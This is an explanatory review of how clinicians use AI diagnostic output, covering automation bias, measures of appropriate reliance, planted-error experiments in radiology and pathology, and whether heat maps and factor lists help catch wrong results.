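# How clinicians use AI evidence: checking the output, deciding the case, learning and discovery

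## What does AI give a clinician, and what can the clinician do with it?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that take in information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a written history, and produce output for a doctor, nurse or other clinician to use. AI evidence is anything such a system shows a clinician about a case, such as a diagnosis, a probability, a marked image or a paragraph of argument. Much of the published work on these systems measures how often the output is correct. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, measures how well clinicians do when they use the output. The two results can be quite different. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a randomised trial of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a program that reads and writes text.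 Physicians with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a 58-year-old smoker with a cough. The AI display beside the X-ray gives a probability of 0.82 for a lung nodule. A heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the result, highlights the top of the right lung.

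The clinician can check the output by looking in the highlighted area for a rounded shadow and ruling out things that look like one, such as the end of a rib or an electrode on the skin. Checking one result for one patient is called validation, a term also used for the separate activity of testing a product before sale.

She also has to decide the case. Whether to order a CT scan for a probable nodule depends on last year's film and on whether the patient would accept surgery if the scan found cancer, and the AI program processed neither.

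What a clinician learns from one case can help her with later patients. If she overlooked the nodule because the collarbone lies across it, she can make a habit of looking behind collarbones and read the next film better without the AI.

Discovery is rarer. Suppose that over some months the program gives high probabilities for films where she can find no nodule, the display keeps highlighting lung that looks normal to her, and some of those patients are later found to have cancer. Either the program is responding to a quirk of the scanner, or the films show an early sign of disease that no textbook describes. She cannot tell which from the display. Finding out would take a study that nobody would have thought to run without it.

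### The forms of AI evidence

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, sorted the explanations that a non-programmer can read into twelve forms, built from features, examples, rules and supplementary information such as the program's overall performance. They tried the forms out on 32 laypeople, who wanted explanations for different purposes: to calibrate their trust, to detect bias, to resolve a disagreement with the AI, to learn from it. The twelve do not include written reasoning or cited sources, which came into clinical use with LLMs. On the invented X-ray, seven forms would look like this:

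| Form | On the X-ray | What the clinician can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Nodule" | Whether it agrees with her own reading | How close the call was |
| Probability | 0.82 | Whether, over many patients, results near 0.82 prove right about 82 times in 100 | Whether this patient is one of the other 18 |
| Marked region | Glow over the right upper lung | Whether anything is there, and whether it is tissue or artefact | What it was about the region that counted |
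| Factor list | Age, smoking and shadow size, with weights | Whether the inputs are correct and point in a medically sensible direction | Whether a factor is a cause or a coincidence |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier films with biopsy results | Whether the likeness is real, and what those patients turned out to have | Whether the program matched them on the likeness she sees |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph leading from shadow to diagnosis | Each stated fact and each step | Whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer |
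| Cited source | A guideline on nodules | Whether the source exists, supports the answer and fits this patient | What contrary sources the search missed |

Working systems combine several of these. For *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) surveyed pairs of radiologists and referring physicians about when they needed explanations of a chest X-ray result, designed a prototype with three physicians, and tried a fuller version with six more. According to *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021), the interface marks the image region a finding is based on, rates the finding on a scale from "unlikely" to "definitely", and shows similar and dissimilar films side by side.

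*Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) describes a thyroid-disease prototype that combines factor lists and similar cases with counterexamples, which show how the diagnosis would change if an input were different. A factor list might show that the diagnosis depends mostly on the patient's age. A counterexample might show that a trivial change in one hormone level would reverse the diagnosis, and an endocrinologist can judge whether that makes sense.

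Sometimes the output alone is enough for clinicians to check an AI system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) follows a team building a system for the care of infants. The clinicians used a graph of the system's predictions in five-second windows, rather than the factor lists or heat maps the developers had assumed they would need. They compared the predictions with their own judgement moment by moment, including when they disagreed with the system. This is one team's account of what won the clinicians' trust, and it doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

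### Explanation since MYCIN, and why the uses conflict

The idea of checking a medical program by reading its reasons goes back at least to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that used about 600 if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book on the project, MYCIN's explanations began when Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the rule in use, written in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the program's questions.

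Two later commands, WHY and HOW, let the physician trace the whole chain of reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether an infection began in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule MYCIN is applying. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), so if the infection began outside the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. Typing HOW traces any of those premises to an earlier rule or to something the physician entered. A physician who doubted the Gram stain could use these commands to see which conclusions depended on it.

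An explanation is plausible if it looks right to an expert, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because each was a translation of the rule the program was running. A neural network trained on X-rays has no such rules, so its heat map comes from an additional calculation, which may or may not reflect how the network reached its answer.

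The chapter gives five reasons for wanting explanations, which overlap only partly: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. MYCIN's rules worked as reminders for someone who already knew the medicine, but they left out the mechanism that connects a rule's premise to its conclusion, which the chapter considers a severe limitation in teaching. So a faithful explanation that is good for checking could still be a poor lesson. Using AI to save time makes this problem worse. If a radiologist sees a bare label before looking at the film and simply accepts it, she may save a minute, but she gets no practice in reading the film.

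Persuasion and checking conflict more directly. The MYCIN group's survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for accepting a consultation program. Rubegni and colleagues point out that the mere presence of an explanation often raises trust, and *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites experiments in which people grew more confident in their decisions without becoming more accurate. Doctors may like an explanation that is equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, but they can't use it to check the output.

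Checking AI output against existing knowledge can hinder discovery. A radiologist who rejects whatever contradicts her knowledge will filter out many errors, but also any new findings. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians worked with AI Clinician, a system that predicts the effects of treatments from historical outcomes and is meant to reveal patterns doctors have not seen. The clinicians who found it most useful treated its output as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment. Such a system is valuable because it can disagree with the doctor, but a disagreement may also mean that the system is wrong.

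### Automation bias: the evidence from aviation

Pilots met these problems before doctors did. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry described accidents in which automatic equipment changed the kind of mistakes crews made but did not eliminate them. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground although an altitude alert had sounded. On another aircraft, a device meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine activated by mistake on a healthy engine, and the crew then shut down the other engine. Wiener and Curry also relayed instructors' reports that copilots lost manual skill on highly automated jets. They knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on this, but some pilots were already switching off the autopilot to stay in practice.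 The medical counterpart is deskilling, in which a clinician loses a skill by letting a machine do the task.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in simulated flights, described it as using automated cues in place of vigilant searching. It leads people to act on wrong prompts, which are errors of commission. For the radiologist, one would be ordering a CT scan for a "nodule" that last year's film shows to be a healed rib. It also leads people to miss what the machine did not flag, which are errors of omission. An example would be missing a second nodule in the left lung because the AI did not highlight it.

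*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events, and these students missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for the students without an aid. On six others its instruction contradicted the gauges, and they followed it 3.92 times on average. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 events against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. These were undergraduates in a laboratory, so the rates do not carry over to medicine. But a clinic that judges an AI system by average accuracy could also see its score improve while the average hides a new kind of error.

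### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude that a clinician feels or reports, while reliance is what the clinician does with the advice. They need separate measures because they can differ. The students in Skitka's study believed the aid's instructions were about 82% accurate, below the true 94%, yet they followed it even when their own gauges contradicted it. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice.

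To measure either one properly, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have a person answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. Without the first answer, nobody can tell a doctor whom the AI corrected from a doctor who knew all along. They then compute two shares:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
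- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. Here are two invented doctors who read the same 100 X-rays with the same AI, and who give the same first answers:

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Doctor A right at the end | Doctor B right at the end |
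|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Each doctor gets 70 diagnoses right alone and 81 with the AI. Doctor A has a RAIR of 18/24, or 75%, and an RSR of 3/10, or 30%. Doctor B has a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 90%. Seven of Doctor A's patients end up with a wrong diagnosis that they would not have had without the AI, compared with one of Doctor B's. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because the number of right final answers here is 60 + 24 × RAIR + 10 × RSR, so a percentage point of RAIR adds more than twice as many right answers as a percentage point of RSR. When the AI is more accurate, there are fewer cases from which to calculate RSR, and a poor RSR is easier to miss.

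The AI alone gets 84 right, so a doctor who copied it every time, with an RSR of zero, would beat both A and B. Complementary performance means that clinician and AI together do better than either alone, which here takes at least 85. A doctor who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would reach 94. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the pair achieves complementary performance. This standard is demanding, and whether a pair can meet it depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Case-by-case checking helps only if a person can recognise some of those errors. If they are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is better on average.

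Studies measure reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, ten used an older one and two used a third. The older approach counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have given that answer anyway (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). By that count, Doctor A over-relies in 13 of 16 cases of wrong advice, whereas RSR would put it at 7 of 10. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing their denominators.

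Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. Schemmer and colleagues tested their own measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Figures for physicians are scarcer and can be imprecise. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both shares in 46 physicians, but only 48 of 736 decisions could count towards RSR.

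### What each kind of study can show

RAIR and RSR require an unaided first answer and a known correct answer, both of which are easy to get in a reader study. In these studies, clinicians judge stored cases outside live care, usually with and without AI. Investigators can plant wrong advice and see who follows it, as in a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews. But no patient is waiting for the result, and investigators often include far more disease or AI errors than a clinic would see. Both differences can change how carefully clinicians look.

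A vignette trial, such as the GPT-4 trial, randomly assigns clinicians to work on written patient cases with or without the AI. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups can reasonably be attributed to the AI. But someone else has already taken the patient's history, so the trial cannot show what happens when a clinician has to choose which facts to collect and type in.

A before-and-after study compares the same clinicians or clinics before and after they start using AI. In Sánchez's example, doctors working without AI assistance found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Such studies observe ordinary practice with real patients, and they can follow slow changes, such as deskilling, that are hard to study in a short experiment. But patients, staff and workload may also have changed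 over the same period, so Sánchez grades the finding a "signal". He reserves "demonstrated" for claims backed by a randomised or prospective comparison. The grades are one reviewer's judgement of studies he selected himself.

Trials in live care randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics, and they give the best evidence on whether care improves. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Such trials usually don't record clinicians' own answers before they see the AI's output, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. Radiologists could also have dismissed some cancers on the AI's advice that they would have caught alone, even though the total was higher. MASAI did track cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and found no excess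 with AI. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

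## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often do not notice when the AI is wrong, and long experience only partly protects them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which investigators plant errors in the AI's advice. An AI's own mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, which clinicians might have got wrong anyway. Investigators can plant errors on easy cases too, and they know which advice the clinicians should have rejected.

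### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image was a suggested category. The investigators had prepared these suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

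The ten correct suggestions at the start matter because the radiologists had little else by which to judge the program. Sánchez describes them as a way to establish its credibility. They are weaker evidence than they look, because a program that is right 90% of the time will get its first ten cases all right about one time in three. But by the time the first error appeared, every suggestion a radiologist had checked had been correct, and checking had started to seem like wasted effort. Clinicians come to trust hospital software in a similar way over months of good results, so starting with ten correct suggestions is a reasonable imitation of practice. Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group that started without them, however, so it is unclear how much of the drop they caused.

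The 79.7% also doesn't show how the inexperienced radiologists would have scored alone, because it includes mammograms that they rated correctly with the help of the suggestion. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice and can't be converted into an RSR.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to advice when it is labelled as coming from an AI. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as the output of an AI system and the others as the opinion of an experienced radiologist. Although the radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as lower in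 quality, and the other physicians did not, the label didn't measurably change the diagnoses in either group. Radiologists performed 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better.

Doctors can apparently sense that advice is wrong and still follow it. Both groups rated wrong advice lower than correct advice, the radiologists much more clearly, and both were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found a similar pattern across other studies. Participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and wrong advice usually lowered their confidence.

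Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, while another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Chance could produce nearly the same split even if no radiologist were more critical or gullible than another. Each radiologist saw only two errors, and if all of them had an even chance of catching each one, about a quarter would catch both and about a quarter would miss both.

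A written diagnosis takes longer to check than an X-ray or mammogram. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested whether training helps. It randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT recommendation for each. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group saw unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the investigators had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

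The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the second group scored 14.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Half of the second group's vignettes came with sound recommendations and half with flawed ones. If the whole loss came from the vignettes with flawed recommendations, scores on those fell by about 28 points on average.

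The trial had no arm without AI, so it does not show whether flawed AI is worse than none. If similar physicians working alone would have scored 70%, even an assistant with errors in half of its recommendations would have helped them slightly, but if they would have scored 80%, it would have harmed them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group either, so although training failed to prevent the problem, we can't rule out that it reduced it.

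The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were flawed. Physicians in one arm also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

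Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines flawed and sound vignettes, so the physicians may have caught more errors, made better use of good advice, or both. The light also gives physicians a second opinion from other models, in addition to reminding them to be careful. Those models may easily spot an error that a person deliberately wrote into a recommendation, but they would be less useful against an error that all three tend to make.

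### When the AI misses something

Errors of omission arise when there is no advice on the screen for a clinician to inspect, unlike the wrong advice discussed so far.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers (median experience 14 years) from the British national breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The investigators chose cases to include many of the tool's own errors: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm.

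On the 14 cancers the tool missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. The difficulty of the cases cannot explain the drop, because the same people read the same images with and without the tool.

On the false alarms, the readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% of these healthy women compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious without the tool. The tool put three prompts on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and only two readers marked it the second time. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

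Both results point towards recalling fewer women for further tests. All ten readers worked unaided first and with the tool second, so a general change between the rounds, such as a stricter standard for recall, could have contributed to both. Varying the order would have separated the effect of such a change from the effect of the tool.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, did vary the order, and they left the model's errors at their natural rate. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. With AI, they missed carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings of carcinoma slides, compared with about 54 misses implied by their unaided sensitivity of 82.7%. The model had also been wrong in 19 of the 35, but only five of those 19 suggest over-reliance, because in the other 14 the pathologist had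 also missed the carcinoma when working alone. Pathologists and model had trouble with the same slides, several of which had artefacts or awkwardly angled cuts.

The tool prevented many more missed carcinomas than it caused. The five it probably caused are still troubling, because the program displayed a low confidence score for every slide involved and the less experienced pathologists followed its prediction anyway.

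### Why errors get through

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. Gaube and colleagues suggest that their physicians anchored on the advice and then looked for signs that agreed with it, but they did not test this. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the pull directly. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. They modelled each final answer as a weighted combination of the two earlier figures:

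final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good policy. When participants had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. However, they still moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, although less far, which suggests anchoring.

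A tissue sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, a participant moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Average error fell, but harmful switches across the threshold that determines the test slightly outnumbered helpful ones.

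If anchoring is the problem, wrong AI output should reduce clinicians' accuracy less when they commit to their own answer before seeing it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, fits this prediction. Participants answered first, and wrong AI feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. These losses are far smaller than those in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a firm comparison.

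Anchoring may also be stronger in hard cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, pathologists working alone were right on 76% of the most difficult tumours. With the assistant, they were right on 95% when its prediction was correct and 31% when it was wrong. On easier tumours, a wrong prediction coincided with a smaller drop, from 92% to 65%. The wrong predictions were the model's real errors and may have fallen on the hardest slides within each group, so the advice probably didn't cause all of the drop.

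Clinicians may also miss the AI's errors because they search less. Gommers and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 breast radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. With AI, the radiologists focused more on lesions and less on the breast as a whole, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers considers this a benefit because it helps radiologists prioritize, but it also makes them less likely to find a cancer that the program hasn't marked.

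In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancer cases with the tool and 0.47 without it. This decline is real but only about 6%, while the number of cancers they found fell by nearly half. Reduced looking can hardly explain all of that loss. The readers may well have looked straight at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

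Clinicians defer to the AI partly because they have learned to expect it to be accurate. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Given those mistaken beliefs, deferring to the AI is sensible.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, also tried to build trust first, by showing nine radiologists five correct findings from a commercial program that detects aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. The radiologists then read 20 scans with and without the program, which raised a false alarm on ten of them. The three novices rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in seven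 of 30 with it. The three most experienced radiologists did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Many participants also assumed, without having seen any evidence, that the manufacturer had tuned the program for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss.

The best test of this explanation is to change what people expect and see whether their reliance changes. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* did this in a visual search task with mammograms. People who knew about the aid's drawbacks relied on it less and still benefited from it. The accuracy figure in the nudge trial may have worked the same way, but those physicians saw it together with the traffic light, so its separate effect is unknown.

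The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates each. But with the countdown, the weight they gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and their wrong answers after a switch were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. This last difference is imprecise because each condition had only 19 switches. A countdown is also a poor substitute for the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

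Finally, some clinicians notice the AI's error and still follow its finding. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. The novices recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms with AI, compared with nine without it. Nobody recorded how many of the extra recommendations came from believing the AI and how many from caution. This matters because better checking doesn't help when a doctor already thinks the AI is wrong.

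### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

The advice was wrong in a quarter of Gaube's cases, 30% of Dratsch's last 40 cases, and half of the vignettes in one arm of Qazi's trial. Sánchez objects that Dratsch's error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

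The objection is clearly right about total harm. At the error rate in Dratsch's study, the inexperienced radiologists' figures average about 62% correct over the 40 mammograms. If the program had been wrong only 2% of the time, the same figures would give more than 78%, barely below their score with perfect advice.

That calculation assumes that radiologists would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. They might catch fewer, because a radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few weeks has less reason to become wary than those in the experiment, who saw one every three or four cases. Research on visual search lends this some support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms, and that people miss a large proportion of targets when targets are rare. Patterson and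 Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe how misses and false alarms both increase when a detection aid fails during a search for rare targets.

Still, applying findings about rare cancers to rare AI errors is an inference. To test it, investigators would have to give comparable groups of clinicians the same system with different error rates, which none of the experiments above did.

The objection also runs together two kinds of error that differ enormously in frequency. Kim and colleagues point out that when a disease is rare, even a very accurate program produces more false alarms than true ones. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Take an imaginary program that detects 95% of aneurysms and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, and run it on 1,000 scans:

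| | Program flags the scan | Program flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm (20 scans) | 19 | 1 |
| No aneurysm (980 scans) | 98 | 882 |

Of the 117 flags, 98 (84%) are false. Real systems can have similar rates. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model, used at hundreds of American hospitals, for which about 88% of alerts were false. The planted rates of false alarms may therefore be too low. Clinicians who work with such a system get used to dismissing its alerts, so the risk shifts towards rejecting correct ones.

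The AI misses an aneurysm in only one of the 883 scans it doesn't flag, so a radiologist would see hundreds of correctly unflagged scans for each miss. Even with 14 missed cancers in 60 cases, Taib's readers found only 39% of them. If rare errors are harder to catch, a radiologist could be even less likely to find that one aneurysm.

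## Do heat maps and lists of factors help clinicians check an AI result?

Heat maps and factor lists often make clinicians more confident in an AI result, but experiments have found little evidence that they help clinicians catch wrong ones. Both are forms of feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of a model's input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the entries in a patient's record, contributed to its output. At best, they show what the output depended on, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether the output is right.

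### How a program makes a heat map

A network gave the hypothetical chest X-ray a probability of 0.82 for a nodule. In occlusion, the simplest way to make a heat map, the program covers a small square of the image with meaningless values and runs the network again. The spot's score is the drop in probability. If covering the top of the right lung lowers the probability to 0.40, that spot scores 0.42. If covering part of the heart lowers it only to 0.81, that spot scores 0.01. The program repeats this across the whole image, then colours each spot by its score.

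Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tried 16 methods on brain MRI scans. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the output changes, needed about 16 minutes per map. Gradient methods are faster because they calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which took 0.6 seconds, uses the activity inside a layer of the network and weights it by its influence on the output. Since the methods measure different things, they can produce different maps from the same network and image.

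If the map is accurate, the radiologist can infer that the result depended on the top of the right lung, but can't tell whether the network responded to a nodule, a rib end or an electrode there. A bright colour also doesn't mean severe disease. Jin and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from 0 to 1, and such maps will usually have bright areas even if no part of the image had much influence on the result.

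### How a program makes a factor list

A common way to make a factor list is to add the facts about a patient one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a program estimates the risk of lung cancer from only two facts:

| Facts included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Smoker | 20% |
| Large shadow | 50% |
| Smoker and large shadow | 80% |

Smoking adds 10 percentage points if the program includes it first and 30 if second, for an average of 20. The shadow adds 40 if included first and 60 if second, for an average of 50. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 10% to 80%, and the clinician sees "large shadow +50, smoker +20".

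These averages are called Shapley values and come from game theory, where they are used to divide winnings among cooperating players. Twenty facts can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of orders.

A clinician can check whether the facts on the list are true. If the patient has never smoked, part of the prediction rests on a mistake in the record. But even if he has smoked, she can't read "+20" as the effect of smoking on his lungs. Removing smoking from the program's calculation would lower the prediction by 30 points, and that number doesn't measure the effect either. The program learned from patterns in records, and smoking may partly be a proxy for something the records leave out.

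### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers can measure plausibility, or how right an explanation looks to an expert, by comparing a heat map with a doctor's outline of the tumour. Nobody can judge by eye whether the map is faithful to what the model computed. One test of faithfulness is to delete the most highlighted parts of the image first and see whether the model's accuracy falls faster than when parts are deleted at random.

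Suppose a network outputs "nodule" and its heat map highlights a round shadow in the lung, but the shadow is a healed rib fracture. The answer is wrong even though the map is plausible and may be completely faithful, since the network may well have used that shadow.

On another film, the network correctly identifies a nodule, but the map highlights a label in the corner. The network may have relied on the label, perhaps because it identifies a ward where many patients have nodules, or it may have used the nodule and the mapping method highlighted the wrong place. Occasionally, an odd map points to a sign of disease that doctors don't know about yet. A radiologist who rejected the result because of the odd map would reject a correct diagnosis.

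Jin and colleagues found that neurosurgeons tended to overlook this distinction. They showed six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, a network's predictions of whether a brain tumour was low-grade or high-grade, along with heat maps. The doctors tended to assume that the maps were faithful, and accepted or rejected the prediction depending on whether the map looked sensible. One gave a map 75 out of 100 because it picked out the tumour well on one type of MRI image but didn't give priority to the type that doctors rely on most. That would be a reasonable criticism of a colleague's reading, but the network may not have used the images the way doctors do.

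The maps did poorly on both counts. To test faithfulness, Jin and colleagues trained a network on artificial scans in which only one type of image reliably revealed the tumour's grade. They confirmed that the network relied on that type, so they knew what a faithful map should highlight. Even with the best of the 16 methods, an average of only 49% of the highlighting fell inside the tumour, and with Grad-CAM, 2% did. This measure penalises blurry maps heavily, because any highlighting that spills over the tumour's edge counts against them.

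Researchers measured how well heat maps from 16 methods matched the tumour on real scans, and compared the scores for correct and incorrect predictions. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of the methods, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could learn little from a single map about whether the prediction was right. When doctors rated the quality of the maps, they agreed with each other only slightly better than chance.

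### Experiments with right and wrong advice

An unfaithful explanation could still improve decisions, for example by making a doctor look twice. One experiment suggests that any such benefit is small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The map always came last, so even that 0.8-point gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

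*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased. For example, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which is close to an ideal case for catching errors with a heat map, but the clinicians mostly missed the errors.

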